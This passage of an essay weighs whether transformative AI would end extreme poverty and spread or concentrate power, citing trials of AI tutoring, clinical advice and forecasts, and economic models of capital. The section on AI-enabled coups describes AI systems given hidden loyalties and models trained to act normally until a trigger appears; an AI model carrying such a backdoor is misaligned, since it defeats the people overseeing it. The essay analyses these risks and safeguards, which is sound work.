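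Donors may not become more generous if AI makes them richer. In the early 1960s they gave about half of one per cent of their national income in aid, and in 2024, when they were several times richer, they gave about a third of one per cent. The amount of aid still rose, because the growth in their income more than offset the smaller share. If AI made donor countries five times richer and they kept giving the same share, aid would exceed $1 trillion a year, and the transfer scheme would take up only about 30 per cent of it. Very fast growth could therefore end extreme poverty without any increase in generosity, provided that donors did not cut the share again and chose to spend the money on the poorest people.

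### Whether AI is necessary or only quicker

Ending poverty does not always require AI. China and South Korea ended nearly all of their extreme poverty without it, and the world could already afford cash transfers to people who are still poor. In some places, war may keep both growth and cash from reaching people, but it is not obvious how transformative AI would stop the fighting.

A more plausible claim is that poverty will not end because the people with the power to end it won't do so. Donors are cutting aid, and some governments of poor countries benefit from policies that keep their citizens poor. If this is the main obstacle, the best argument for AI is that it might make useful things so cheap that they spread without much help from donors or governments. AI that only gave better advice would not overcome this obstacle.

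The claim that poverty would end sooner with AI is easier to defend, and it is enough for premise 4. The World Bank's *AI offers lifeline to developing economies in an era of weak growth* (2026) says that AI could let developing countries do in a decade what might otherwise take a century, if governments first fix shortages of electricity, internet access and skills, and improve weak institutions. Indermit Gill, the Bank's chief economist, said that poor countries "do not need large models or big data centers" to benefit. If he is right, a pause in developing more powerful systems would leave many of the gains available, since people could keep adapting existing tools.

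How much longer a pause would keep people poor depends on how fast their countries are growing without AI. Suppose, for illustration, that transformative AI would arrive in ten years and immediately raise growth in income per person to 10 per cent a year in every poor country. Someone on $2 a day in a country with no growth would escape extreme poverty after about 14 years, or about 24 with a ten-year pause, and would never escape without AI. In a country where income per person already grows by 1.8 per cent a year, the same person would escape after about 12 years with AI, 20 or 21 with the pause, and 23 without AI.

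The people in the stagnant country therefore lose the full ten years, and many would die before then. Some models of AI timing give extra weight to such losses because they fall on the worst off. Rich countries could spare these people most of the wait by funding transfers during the pause, which would cost about $3.2 trillion over the decade at today's prices and number of recipients. But donors have cut their aid budgets since 2023, so it would be unwise to count on this.

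## Whether the gains from AI would reach poor countries

Premise 5 is that enough of AI's gains would reach poor countries to reduce poverty there. Researchers have tested AI tools in African classrooms, clinics and small businesses, with mixed results. Tutoring raised test scores, but medical advice has not yet made patients measurably healthier. These trials used chatbots from 2023 to 2025, which are far less capable than transformative AI would be. They can show how people in poor countries take up a useful tool, but not what would happen to a country if machines could do the work it exports. Economists have had to study that question using models and the history of earlier technologies.

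### Tutoring in Nigerian schools

The most encouraging trial, reported in *From Chalkboards to Chatbots* (De Simone, Tiberti and colleagues, 2025), offered an after-school English programme to pupils of about 15 at nine state schools in Benin City, Nigeria. A lottery gave places to 657 of the 1,328 who applied. Over six weeks in 2024, these pupils could attend twelve 90-minute sessions, working in pairs with Microsoft Copilot, a free chatbot that then ran on OpenAI's GPT-4. A teacher gave them an opening prompt and kept them on task.

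Lottery winners scored 0.31 standard deviations higher than losers on a final test, enough to move a pupil from the middle of the class to about the 62nd percentile. Some of the questions were about AI and computers, which the winners had just spent six weeks using. The gain in English alone was 0.24 standard deviations, and 0.21 on the schools' ordinary English exam.

De Simone and colleagues equate the overall gain with one and a half to two years of schooling. This figure is large partly because pupils in poorer countries often learn little in a year. *Five recent AI tutoring studies*, a post on the forum LessWrong, traces such conversions to an estimate that a school year there adds only 0.15 to 0.21 standard deviations. De Simone and colleagues also predict gains of 1.2 to 2.2 standard deviations from a full year of the programme. The higher figure, which would take an average pupil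 into the top 2 per cent, rests on their assumption that later sessions would help as much as early ones.

Only 64 per cent of the trial's winners and 50 per cent of its losers took the final test, although the gains remained after the researchers adjusted for this. A more serious weakness is that the losers got no extra lessons. The trial therefore compares up to 18 hours of supervised English practice with none, and textbooks might have produced some of the gain just as well. *One Click Away* (Oreopoulos and Low, 2026) reports a two-year American school experiment in which pupils who had an AI tutor alongside online exercises gained about as much as pupils usually do from the exercises alone. Most seldom asked the tutor for help.

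A longer trial in Ghana tested Rori, a maths tutor on WhatsApp, with 637 children aged 8 to 14. After eight months, children with the tutor had improved by 5.13 points on a 35-question test, compared with 2.12 points for the others, although a quarter of the children had dropped out of the trial because they attended school irregularly.

How students use a chatbot may matter as much as whether they have one. *Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI* (2026) describes a trial in which 95 undergraduates revised an engineering topic. Those who followed a set method for questioning the AI scored 0.86 standard deviations higher than those with only lecture slides, while those who used it as they liked gained almost nothing. But in another trial, 572 students at the University of Nottingham learned no more Esperanto with ChatGPT than without it, even with brief written guidance.

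In Benin City, pupils from better-off families and those with higher marks gained the most. Many of the poorer pupils had hardly used a computer before. The researchers could only work in schools with a computer lab, and even there, power cuts and lost connections interrupted the sessions.

### Medical advice in Kenya and Nigeria

In Kenya, clinical officers with three years of medical training treat most patients in primary care. Penda Health, a network of private clinics in Nairobi, gave half of its officers a tool called AI Consult, which checks the patient's record as the officer types and gives a red warning if something looks dangerous. *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues, 2025) compared 39,849 visits to officers with and without the tool. Independent doctors read a sample of 5,666 records and found that officers with the tool made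 16 per cent fewer errors in diagnosis and 13 per cent fewer in treatment.

In follow-up calls, 3.8 per cent of patients whose officer had the tool said they were not feeling better, compared with 4.3 per cent of the others, a difference that could easily be due to chance. OpenAI, which makes the model behind the tool, paid for the study and helped to analyse it.

A later, smaller trial in the same network took patients' health as its main outcome. *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care* (Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues, *Nature Medicine*, 2026) describes the trial, which enrolled 9,691 patients at 16 clinics. Within two weeks, treatment had failed for 2.2 per cent of patients whose officer had AI and 2.0 per cent of those whose officer did not. After adjusting for differences between officers and clinics, the researchers estimated that AI's true effect was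 between 13 fewer and one more treatment failure per thousand patients. A small benefit is quite possible, but a large one is unlikely. As in the first study, officers with AI wrote better notes.

*Does LLM Assistance Improve Healthcare Delivery?* (Abaluck, Pless and colleagues, 2026) describes a trial in Kano, northern Nigeria, that suggests why notes can improve without patients getting better. Health workers at two private clinics wrote a care plan for each of 660 patients, then revised it after reading a language model's comments. A doctor also examined every patient and judged both plans, and for most of the trial could not tell which plan was the revised one.

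The health workers liked the advice and changed their prescriptions for more than half of the patients. Academic doctors who read only the notes preferred the revised plans, but the doctors who had examined the patients saw little or no improvement. The advice removed some needless malaria tests but added needless tests for anaemia and urinary infections. The health workers followed about a third of the recommendations and were barely better than chance at choosing the good ones.

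The model in Kano had only what a health worker had noticed and written down to work from. When Abaluck and colleagues gave it the doctor's account of the symptoms instead, its advice improved but closed only a small part of the gap between the health workers' plans and the doctors'. Korom's 16 per cent figure also comes from people reading notes, so it probably overstates what patients gained.

At Penda, AI Consult cost 4 cents per patient, less than patients saved on antibiotics. But Penda had been using electronic records since 2017, and its officers still ignored most of the tool's serious warnings until managers began coaching them and showing them how they compared with colleagues. A rural clinic with no computer would have to pay for much more than the model. It might also gain more, because Penda's care was already better than most.

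### Advice for shopkeepers and farmers

Business advice from AI has helped some people and harmed others. Otis, Clarke and colleagues (2024) recruited 640 small-business owners in Kenya for *The Uneven Impact of Generative AI on Entrepreneurial Performance*. Half could consult a GPT-4 adviser on WhatsApp, and the other half got a standard business guide. Four in five had never used generative AI, according to MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *How AI Helps the Best and Hurts the Rest*.

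In the version that *Management Science* later published, the researchers detected no average effect on revenue or profit. But owners who had been doing badly before the trial did nearly 10 per cent worse with the adviser, while those who had been doing well may have gained more than 15 per cent. If the two groups were the same size, the average effect would be a gain of about 2.5 per cent, which is hard to detect among a few hundred businesses whose revenue changes from month to month.

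Results for subgroups are less reliable than results for the full sample, but the difference between the two groups is fairly clear. Both groups asked similar questions and got similar answers, so the difference seems to have come from which suggestions the owners chose to follow. A better model might give fewer bad suggestions, but owners would still need to know which suggestions suit their business.

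Weather forecasts require less from their users. An Indian farmer who sows after the first rains can lose the seed if a dry spell follows. In 2025 India's agriculture ministry texted 38 million farmers AI forecasts of when the monsoon would arrive. The University of Chicago's *Artificial intelligence is helping Indian farmers adapt to climate change* says researchers there and at several Indian institutes compared forecasting models for the ministry. *Decision-oriented benchmarking to transform AI weather forecast access* (2026) reports that the chosen forecasts correctly predicted an unusual pause in the monsoon's advance. The pause lasted about 20 days, long enough to ruin a crop sown too early.

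In Precision Development's *Pioneering AI-powered weather forecasting for 38 million Indian farmers*, the economist Michael Kremer says that AI weather forecasts probably earn farmers more than $100 for every dollar the government spends on them. Earlier research makes a good return plausible. In one study described in Precision Development's *Scaling farmers’ access to accurate, timely, and relevant weather forecasts*, farmers planted less land, and so risked less money, when they learned that the growing season would be shorter than they had expected.

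Kremer's figure is a projection, though, and a high return on a very cheap service can still amount to little money. If the messages cost a hypothetical 5 cents per farmer, a return of 100 to 1 would give each farmer $5 a year, or less than 2 cents a day. This is well worth doing, but someone who lives on $2 a day needs another dollar a day to escape extreme poverty.

The messages reached people who had no smartphone and had never heard of a language model. The researchers now hope to do the same elsewhere. *India’s AI monsoon predictions inspire investment* mentions 30 countries, with forecasts for East and West Africa to be tested first. Of the tools described here, this one comes closest to reaching the extremely poor, who mostly live in the countryside. Penda's patients, by contrast, live in a capital city, and insurance covered more than half of the visits in Korom's study.

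### From a useful tool to a higher income

Nearly 600 million people in Sub-Saharan Africa have no electricity. The International Telecommunication Union, a UN agency, estimated in 2025 that 23 per cent of people in low-income countries used the internet, compared with 94 per cent in high-income ones. Many people who are online lack basic computer skills. *The Next Great Divergence* (Schellekens, 2025), a presentation for the United Nations Development Programme (UNDP), reports that only one in four city dwellers in Asia and the Pacific, and fewer than one in five people in the countryside, can use simple spreadsheet functions.

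Language is another barrier. AI companies train their models mostly on English and a few other widely written languages. They usually charge by the token, a fragment of text that may be a whole word in English but a single syllable in another language. Petrov and colleagues found in 2023 that the same passage could take up to 15 times as many tokens in one language as in another. Newer models have narrowed the gap, but speakers of small languages still tend to pay more for worse answers. This problem did not arise in the Benin City trial because the pupils were learning English.

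Governments would also have to deliver many of AI's benefits. The monsoon forecasts depended on a ministry that had millions of farmers' phone numbers. An AI system for finding families in need is little use to a government with no register of who lives where. Schellekens warns that the poorest people could lose out on welfare because they are missing from the data.

People may make little use of a new technology even after it reaches their country. The economists Diego Comin and Bart Hobijn estimated in 2010 that countries had adopted 15 major technologies an average of 45 years after their invention, with shorter delays for more recent ones. In *If Technology Has Arrived Everywhere, Why Has Income Diverged?* (2018), Comin and Martí Mestieri followed 25 technologies over two centuries and measured how long each took to reach a country and how heavily people there used it afterwards. They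 found that the delays in poor countries have moved closer to those in rich ones, but the gap in use has grown. They attribute much of the divergence in incomes in the nineteenth century to slow arrival, and the divergence in the twentieth to light use.

Suppose AI doubles output wherever people use it, and it becomes available everywhere on the same day. If a rich country uses it for 60 per cent of its work and a poor country for 10 per cent, their output rises by 60 and 10 per cent respectively. If the rich country was ten times as rich to begin with, it is now about 14.5 times as rich.

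The poor country has still gained 10 per cent, however. Premise 5 is about poverty, so a widening gap does not refute it as long as the poor are also getting richer. But a gain that small would do little to shorten the decades that many people face below the poverty line.

### Who already uses AI

UNDP's *The Next Great Divergence*, the report behind Schellekens's presentation, says that AI reached 1.2 billion users in three years, nearly 70 per cent of them in developing countries. Because about five sixths of the world's people live in those countries, these figures imply that roughly 12 per cent of people there use AI, compared with 26 per cent elsewhere. The differences are even larger within the developing world, where only about 5 per cent of people use AI in many low-income countries, while two in three do in some rich ones.

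Data from AI companies show a similar gap. Microsoft estimated in January 2026 that 24.7 per cent of working-age people in the richer "Global North" had used generative AI in the second half of 2025, against 14.1 per cent in the "Global South". The gap had widened slightly since the first half of the year. Anthropic reported in September 2025 that people in Singapore used Claude 4.6 times as much as expected from their share of the world's working-age population. The figure was 0.27 in India and 0.2 in Nigeria. Because Anthropic's figures cover only Claude, they are a poor guide to a country's overall AI use, especially if many people there prefer free or Chinese models.

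The International Monetary Fund (IMF) has estimated how many jobs AI could affect in each group of countries. Its 2024 study *Gen-AI* separated the jobs in which AI would probably help the worker from those in which it might replace much of what the worker does. The IMF also scores countries from 0 to 1 on how ready they are to use AI, based on their digital infrastructure, skills, innovation and laws.

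| IMF country group | Jobs AI could affect | AI likely to help | AI may replace | Readiness score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Advanced | 60% | 27% | 33% | 0.68 |
| Emerging | 40% | 16% | 24% | 0.46 |
| Low-income | 26% | 8% | 18% | 0.32 |

The poorest countries have the fewest jobs at risk from AI, but also less to gain from current AI, because so many of their people farm or do other manual work. An IMF working paper, *The Global Impact of AI* (2025), modeled the world economy with differences like these and found that AI could raise growth in advanced economies by more than twice as much as in low-income ones. Better preparation would narrow the gap but not close it.

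UNDP also warns of a growing gap between countries, but says governments can avoid this by investing in skills, internet access and sensible regulation. It estimates that AI could add about 2 percentage points to annual growth once people use it widely. This would make a big difference in countries where income per person has hardly grown for years, but few people there use AI.

### How AI could make a poor country poorer

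Anton Korinek and Joseph Stiglitz argued in *Artificial Intelligence, Globalization, and Strategies for Economic Development* (2021) that AI could reverse much of what poor countries have gained from trade over the past fifty years. Cheap labour is the main thing many of them have to sell. If machines can do the same work for less, a whole country can become worse off even as the world becomes richer. A government can tax those who gain from automation within its own country and compensate those who lose their jobs, but a government in Manila or Dhaka cannot tax a bank in New York that has stopped buying its people's labour.

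An imaginary call centre in a country that exports such services charges an American bank $1 per call. Each employee answers six calls an hour, which brings in $6, of which $3 goes on wages and $3 on rent, equipment and managers.

1. An AI system starts answering calls for 25 cents each. At that price an hour of the employee's work brings in $1.50, which would not cover the rent and equipment even if the employee worked for nothing.
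2. The bank keeps the call centre only for the difficult calls that AI can't handle. If those are a fifth of the total, four in five employees lose their jobs.
3. They look for work in shops, offices and factories, and wages there fall because more people are competing for the jobs. Former employees also buy less from local shops and send less money to relatives in their home villages.
4. The country earns fewer dollars from exports. Its currency loses value, so imported fuel, medicine and fertiliser cost everyone more. An hour of the country's labour now buys fewer foreign goods, which economists call a fall in its terms of trade.
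5. Tax revenue falls just when the government needs money to retrain people.

The loss may be temporary. Suppose that these services bring in 8 per cent of national income and that AI cuts their earnings by three quarters. The country loses 6 per cent of its income if the people who lost their jobs produce nothing else. To make up for this, the rest of the economy would have to become about 6.5 per cent more productive. If AI added 2 percentage points to growth there, as UNDP thinks possible, the recovery would take a little over three years. If the country used AI as little as many low-income countries do now, the recovery could take decades.

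Garment factories are safer for now, because current AI mostly affects office work and robots still struggle to handle limp fabric. But these factories matter more to the poorest countries. South Korea and Bangladesh both began their industrial growth with clothing. If robots could sew well, brands could make clothes close to their customers instead. A country hoping to follow Bangladesh would then never get those factories, and the loss would not appear in any statistics.

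This may have begun before AI. Dani Rodrik's *Premature Deindustrialization* (2016) showed that manufacturing's share of employment now peaks at a much earlier stage of development than it used to. In Britain, Sweden and Italy, it peaked when income per person was around $14,000 at 1990 prices. In India and many African countries, it seemed to have peaked at about $700. Rodrik argues that machines and Asian competition had lowered the world price of manufactured goods, so newcomers could no longer make them at a profit. Asian exporters largely escaped the trend. In 2022, Kruse, Mensah and colleagues found that manufacturing in Africa had been gaining workers again, though mostly in small unregistered firms that sell to local customers.

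An IMF paper by Alonso, Berg and colleagues, *Will the AI Revolution Cause a Great Divergence?* (2020), models a case closer to transformative AI. Robots can replace workers everywhere, and the rich country differs from the poor one only in being more productive. Robots are a better investment in the rich country because they save higher wages there. Money therefore leaves the poor country to pay for robots in the rich one, and the poor country's output falls for a time. If robots can replace only unskilled workers, the poor country's terms of trade worsen and the loss may be permanent.

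The model leaves out several ways a poor country might benefit, such as new medicines and AI advice that costs almost nothing. Richer foreigners would also probably buy more of what machines cannot make, such as copper and beach holidays. But Korinek and Stiglitz point out that new technology may save on raw materials as well as labour, which would hurt countries that depend on exporting them.

### Phones and open models

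Those who expect AI to help poor countries reply that it is spreading faster than earlier technologies did. Electricity and railways needed decades of construction before they reached most people, whereas anyone with a phone and a signal can use a chatbot. Developers can also download open models, which are published for anyone to run, and adapt them to local languages without permission from an American company. Microsoft found that DeepSeek, a free Chinese chatbot with open models, was especially popular in Africa.

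Mobile phones are a good precedent. In Kenya, most households adopted M-Pesa, a service for sending money by text message, within a few years. Nobody designed it to end poverty, but it did more for poor people than many aid projects. Tavneet Suri and William Jack estimated in 2016 that it had lifted 194,000 households, about 2 per cent of Kenya's total, out of poverty, partly by making it easier for women to leave subsistence farming and start small businesses.

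Even so, 98 per cent of households were not lifted out of poverty by M-Pesa, and some of them are still poor. Comin and Mestieri's history would also lead one to expect a recent technology to arrive quickly. Their work suggests that its effect on incomes depends on how much people go on to use it, and so far the poorest countries use AI very little.

With transformative AI, poor people might gain mainly because the things they buy become cheaper. This could more than make up for lower wages, depending on which prices fall. If a farming family spends 60 per cent of its income on food and AI halves the price of everything else, its usual shopping costs 20 per cent less. It could then lose up to a fifth of its income without being worse off. Such a family would hardly benefit from cheaper software and entertainment, but it would benefit a great deal from cheaper fertiliser or drought-resistant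 seeds, particularly if it could still sell its crops at a good price.

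## Whether AI would spread power or concentrate it

A poor family could get cheaper food and medicine from AI and still lose its say in who governs. Premise 6 is that AI would spread power, or that people can make it do so. This is most convincing for AI that helps people do their jobs, as most AI does in 2026, and least convincing for AI that could do those jobs alone, which advocates of rapid growth are counting on.

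### How AI could spread power

Expert help is expensive, which favours people who can pay for it. A tenant in a dispute with a big landlord often has no lawyer, while the landlord has several. A chatbot can explain what her lease allows and draft a letter. It can also give a shop with three employees help with contracts and tax that once required a separate department.

If a tenant uses a chatbot for legal help, the landlord can use the same one, so the tenant gains only if extra legal work matters less once a case has been argued well. *Is labor a luxury in the long run?* (2026), Trammell's essay for Forethought, an organisation that researches advanced AI, calls legal services a "contest good" because what matters is how much each side has compared with its opponent. Once both sides have argued a case well enough, more argument may hardly affect the verdict, and cheap expertise then helps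 the weaker side. In war, however, forces may be so large that luck no longer saves the weaker side. The side that spends the most then wins, and cheaper AI helps whoever can buy the most of it.

Open-weight models make it harder for anyone to monopolise AI. Once a company has published a model's weights (the numbers that determine how it responds), it cannot switch off other people's copies. Epoch AI, a group that tracks AI progress, found in August 2025 that models able to run on a consumer graphics card match the best AI from no more than a year earlier (*Open-weight models*).

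Competition may also stop AI companies from keeping most of the gains. If several firms sell nearly the same service, each has to cut its price towards cost, and customers keep the rest of the benefit. The economist William Nordhaus estimated in 2004 that American innovators had kept only about 2 per cent of the value their inventions created after the Second World War. In their December 2025 essay *Capital in the 22nd Century*, Trammell and the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel point out that railways did more for people who bought and sold goods than for those who owned the lines, though the essay is mainly a warning about inequality.

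Abundance might also make politics less bitter. If output per person grew fiftyfold, a 1 per cent tax could pay everyone half of today's average income. In *Dos Capital*, the blogger Zvi says he would happily accept a thousand times what he has now in a world where other people own galaxies. But he agrees that people are often right to fear inequality because wealth can buy power. People could still fight over control of the government and the army, since a country has only one of each however rich it becomes.

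### Rulers who no longer need their people

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) argues that people could lose their influence without a coup or a machine rebellion. People influence governments and companies deliberately, by voting, striking and choosing what to buy, but they also have influence because governments and companies need them. About 60 per cent of American output goes to labour, and consumer spending makes up about 70 per cent of the economy. Firms therefore have to make things people want, and governments need a population that can work and pay tax.

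Suppose a government spends $1,000 a year on each citizen's education and health, which raises that citizen's earnings by $5,000, and taxes the increase at 30 per cent. It gets back $1,500, so the spending pays for itself even if the government doesn't care about its citizens. If AI cuts the value of their work by 80 per cent, the government gets back only $300. It then loses $700 per citizen and will keep spending only if it is generous or if voters can still remove it.

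In a 2025 series of essays, Luke Drago and Rudolf Laine called this problem the intelligence curse, after the "resource curse" that some political scientists see in oil states. A government funded by oil has less need to tax its people, and so less reason to listen to them. Taxes on data centres could have the same effect.

Rulers also need people to carry out their orders. In August 1991 a coup by Soviet hardliners collapsed within three days, partly because special forces would not storm the Russian parliament. A ruler with an army of autonomous weapons would not face this risk unless the designers had built the weapons to reject some orders.

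Kulveit and colleagues expect the losses in different areas to reinforce each other. A company that keeps people in charge of decisions may lose business to one that leaves decisions to faster AI systems. The winners can then spend some of their profits lobbying against limits on automation. In the milder outcome, people grow richer while their share of the economy shrinks, so many may not notice what they are losing. In the worse one, AI systems outbid people for land and energy until many people cannot afford necessities.

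Oil states are the closest thing to a test of this theory, and the results are mixed. The political scientist Michael Ross found in 2001 that countries that relied more on oil exports tended to be less democratic. Stephen Haber and Victor Menaldo followed countries over many decades and reported in 2011 that growing dependence on oil and minerals did not generally make them more autocratic. Norway was a stable democracy before it found oil and still is one. Its example is encouraging for countries that are already democratic, but Norwegians still have jobs and pay tax on their wages, and no modern state has governed a population whose work was worth almost nothing.

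Trammell and Patel think democracy could survive even then. They suggest that people can have power because they can destroy things, not only because others need their work, and that societies could deliberately keep enough of this power in many hands, much as people go to the gym once work no longer keeps them fit. Kulveit replied in a comment that biological weapons, which the essay mentions, threaten people far more than a state that runs on machines. If such threats worked, the state would have a reason to treat its own population as a danger. His reply is persuasive, and elections, courts and legal limits on military AI look much safer, provided people secure them while governments still need their work.

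### A small group seizing power

Gradual disempowerment might take decades, whereas a coup can succeed in days. Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025) considers how a few people, most likely political leaders, military officials or the heads of AI companies, could use AI to take over even an established democracy. It concerns AI that outperforms the best human experts in fields such as strategy and weapons development, which was well beyond what existed when the report appeared. Such AI would make a coup easier in three ways:

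- Leaders could replace soldiers and officials with AI systems that obey only them, and so would need far fewer willing supporters.
- Someone in charge of an AI project could give its systems a hidden loyalty, which could pass to later systems that the earlier ones help to build.
- A few people could keep the most capable AI for themselves, perhaps by claiming that security required it.

There is some evidence that the second of these is possible. Researchers have trained models to behave normally until a particular trigger appears and then do something else. The danger would remain even if engineers learned to make AI reliably do what its operators want, because a perfectly obedient army would also obey a usurper.

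Most of Forethought's proposed safeguards would make it hard to seize power without many people's cooperation. AI companies would train their systems to refuse to help with a coup, have several outside groups test whether the systems refuse, and search models and training data for hidden loyalties. Their security would have to hold even against their own senior executives. They would share their best systems with several independent bodies. Governments would write these duties into laws and contracts, buy military AI from more than one supplier, and ensure that no one person commanded enough of it to stage a coup. Forethought also advises governments not to merge AI development into a single national project unless that is necessary to reduce some other risk.

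Forethought admits that a powerful leader could remove some of these safeguards on the way to a coup. It still expects the safeguards to help, partly because one person cannot remove all of them and partly because some leaders would never think of seizing power without an obvious opportunity. Nobody can say with much confidence how likely such a coup is. Coups have been rare in stable democracies, but those democracies all had human soldiers, so their record may not hold once AI can replace them.

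### When income comes from ownership

Concentrated wealth could also lead to concentrated power. Trammell and Patel think Piketty was wrong about the past but will probably be right about a future with advanced robots and AI. Capital has normally earned lower returns as it became more plentiful, because a worker with two hands has little use for a third hammer. Robots that needed no workers would remain useful however many there were.

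Economists measure how easily capital can replace labour with a number called the elasticity of substitution, σ. In a standard model,

capital income / labour income = constant × (capital / labour)^((σ − 1)/σ)

Suppose the owners of capital receive a third of all income, and capital per worker then doubles. Their share falls to 20 per cent if σ, the elasticity of substitution between capital and labour, is 0.5, and rises to 41 per cent if σ is 2. With σ at 2, a hundredfold increase in capital per worker would instead raise their share to 83 per cent. Most estimates based on past data put σ below 1. Trammell and Patel expect AI to push it above 1, and they expect the owners' share to eventually approach 100 per cent.

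People own very unequal amounts of capital. The richest 1 per cent of American households hold 54 per cent of the public shares that households own, and the poorer half hold 1 per cent. About a quarter of Americans have no net wealth. Many others have most of their savings in a house, which would be of little use for building robots.

The Gini coefficient, a common measure of inequality, is 0 if everyone has the same income and 1 if one person has all of it. The American figure is 0.42 before redistribution, and the highest on record for any country is 0.63, for South Africa in 2014. Trammell and Patel suggest that full automation could raise the coefficient to about 0.95, even if everyone saved the same share of their income and earned the same return.

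If returns differed, the gap would keep growing. Take two equal fortunes, one earning 10 per cent a year and the other 8 per cent, whose owners reinvest everything. After t years, the larger is

(1.10 / 1.08)^t

times the size of the smaller. That is 2.5 times after fifty years, 6.3 times after a century and 39 times after two centuries. A tax of about 1.8 per cent a year on the faster-growing fortune would be enough to keep them equal.

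Rich investors can often earn higher returns because they can pay for better advice and put money into companies that don't sell shares to the public. Such companies' share of American corporate capital has risen from 8 per cent in 2000 to 19 per cent. If that continues, competition among AI companies may do little to spread wealth. It would lower their prices and profits, but much of the gain would go to the owners of chips, power stations and robot factories.

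### How inequality could become permanent

Today people without money can overtake the rich because the rich need other people's talent. Jeff Bezos founded the rocket company Blue Origin two years before Elon Musk founded SpaceX, and for years had much more money to spend, but SpaceX's engineers put their company far ahead. If an AI system matched the best engineer, anyone who could pay for the chips could run thousands of copies of it. Talented people would then have little to sell, and money would buy results much more reliably than it does now.

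If everyone earned the same rate of return and saved the same share of it, someone with a billion dollars and someone with ten thousand would both get richer, but the first would always have 100,000 times as much as the second. Someone who started with nothing would still have nothing, apart from gifts or government payments.

In the past, heirs often spent family fortunes, and wars and revolutions destroyed many others. Trammell and Patel think both could become rarer. Families already use trusts that stop heirs from spending the capital, and governments might use AI to make themselves very hard to overthrow. A family that did lose its fortune would have almost no way to earn it back.

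They expect poor countries to stop catching up for a similar reason. Once cheap labour lost its value, each country's income would depend mostly on the capital it started with. A few could live on income from oil or minerals, but natural resources earn only about 5 per cent of world income.

### Objections to the argument about capital

In *Will AI Prove Piketty Right?* (2026), the economist Brian Albrecht thinks Trammell and Patel jump to an extreme case. He says owners' share of income could rise to 60 or 70 per cent and then stop. It would approach 100 per cent only if human work became worthless or if capital kept outgrowing labour without limit. That growth would require new capital always to return, after wear and obsolescence, more than the 3 to 5 per cent a year that he assumes savers demand.

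Fast progress makes that harder, because machines become obsolete sooner. Trammell and Patel themselves cite an estimate that AI chips lose 30 per cent of their value each year. If a chip earns 40 cents a year for every dollar it cost, its owner makes a 10 per cent return. If chips become so plentiful that it earns only 33 cents, the return falls to 3 per cent, and savers may stop buying more. Given Albrecht's argument, a share of 100 per cent looks unlikely, but owners would still gain a great deal of influence if their share rose from about a third to 70 per cent.

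People may also keep paying for some things, such as live music, because a person makes or does them. Trammell considers this in his follow-up essay. In one of his examples, workers eventually receive nearly all income even if people have only a mild preference for human work, because robots make everything else so plentiful that more of it is worth almost nothing. He doubts this will happen, mainly because other things will stay scarce too and better entertainment will compete for people's time. Arts, entertainment and recreation make up only 1.1 per cent of the American economy, slightly less than mining.

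Wages can rise even as labour's share of income falls. If that share fell from 60 to 5 per cent while the economy grew fiftyfold, total wages would more than quadruple. But the owners of capital would receive 19 times as much as all workers combined, instead of two thirds as much. Whether this is a good outcome depends on how much political influence their money could buy.

Redistribution would become easier in one respect, because governments would no longer have to worry about discouraging hard work. But capital can move abroad. Suppose two countries have equal amounts of it, one raises its tax, and investors put everything they earn into the other. With a 5 per cent return, the low-tax country has twice as much capital as the other after about eight years. With a 100 per cent return, this takes seven months. Trammell and Patel therefore want countries to agree on a tax on capital, but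 are not optimistic about it. Albrecht warns that such a tax would hurt workers as long as their wages depend on having machines to work with.

Zvi objects that all this assumes people will still own the capital and the law will protect their property. If AI systems were allowed to own things and could invest better than people, they would end up with most of the wealth. If a few people controlled the machines that enforce the law, everyone else's property would be safe only as long as it suited those few.

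### The AI industry in 2026

So far, good models have spread much more widely than the hardware that runs them. Epoch AI found in May 2026 that the best open-weight models had trailed the best closed ones by an average of four months since January, or 8 points on its Capabilities Index, which is about the gap between OpenAI's GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. In October 2025, it had estimated the lag at around three months. Lambert (2026) warned in *Reading today's open-closed performance gap* that a single number hides differences between capabilities. Epoch AI estimated in October 2026 that the lag in cyber capabilities was six to seven months.

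Even so, the open models are good enough to compete for customers. In *Are Open Models Catching Up?*, Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026) judged that two Chinese models, GLM 5.3 and Kimi K3, could do many of the coding tasks that had helped push Anthropic's annual revenue above $65 billion.

Open models spread dangerous abilities too. In October 2026 Epoch reported that GLM 5.3 had turned published security fixes for the Firefox browser into working attacks, for roughly $1,000 each, before users had received the fixes. The supply of good open models also depends on a few companies, many of them Chinese, continuing to give them away.

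Control of hardware is more concentrated. Epoch AI's data, which do not cover every owner, show that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle owned 71 per cent of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025, up from 63 per cent in early 2024. According to Epoch AI's *Who owns the world’s compute?*, Google alone holds about a quarter of the AI computing power sold since 2022.

The leading laboratories use more similar amounts of computing power. The table gives estimates for December 2025 from Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026), measured in equivalents of Nvidia's H100 chip.

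| Laboratory | Computing power used (H100 equivalents) | Share of the five's total |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1.74 million | 28% |
| Google DeepMind | 1.58 million | 26% |
| Anthropic | 1.19 million | 19% |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 1.00 million | 16% |
| SpaceXAI | 0.62 million | 10% |

These figures are uncertain, and Google DeepMind's could be between 1 million and 2.5 million. OpenAI and Anthropic rent nearly all their computing power, some of it from companies that sell competing models. Anyone offering an open model to millions of people would need the same kinds of chips.

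Money is also flowing to more than one laboratory. As Anthropic's revenue passed $65 billion a year, OpenAI had committed to spend about $50 billion on computing power in 2026. These five laboratories still use less than half of the world's AI computing power, but Epoch AI expects that the top ones may take a much larger share within a few years.

### What decides the outcome, and whether speed matters

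The current market gives some support to the prediction that AI will spread power, but companies and governments still need human workers. The more completely AI replaces those workers, the weaker that evidence becomes. Such replacement is also a problem for the argument that we should favour AI because stagnation entrenches elites, since a stagnant world would probably still need workers and soldiers, who could go on strike or refuse to shoot.

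The second half of premise 6, that people can make AI spread power, is more plausible. Governments could tax capital, give citizens shares in it, and buy military AI from several suppliers. They would have to act before a small group became strong enough to stop them, so the speed of AI progress matters.

First, faster progress makes a lead of a few months more valuable. Open models are four months behind, a gap of 8 points. If AI research sped up fivefold and they stayed four months behind, the gap would grow to 40 points, more than the difference between the original GPT-4 and GPT-5.5. The followers could also use AI to speed up their research, but those with few chips would struggle to keep up.

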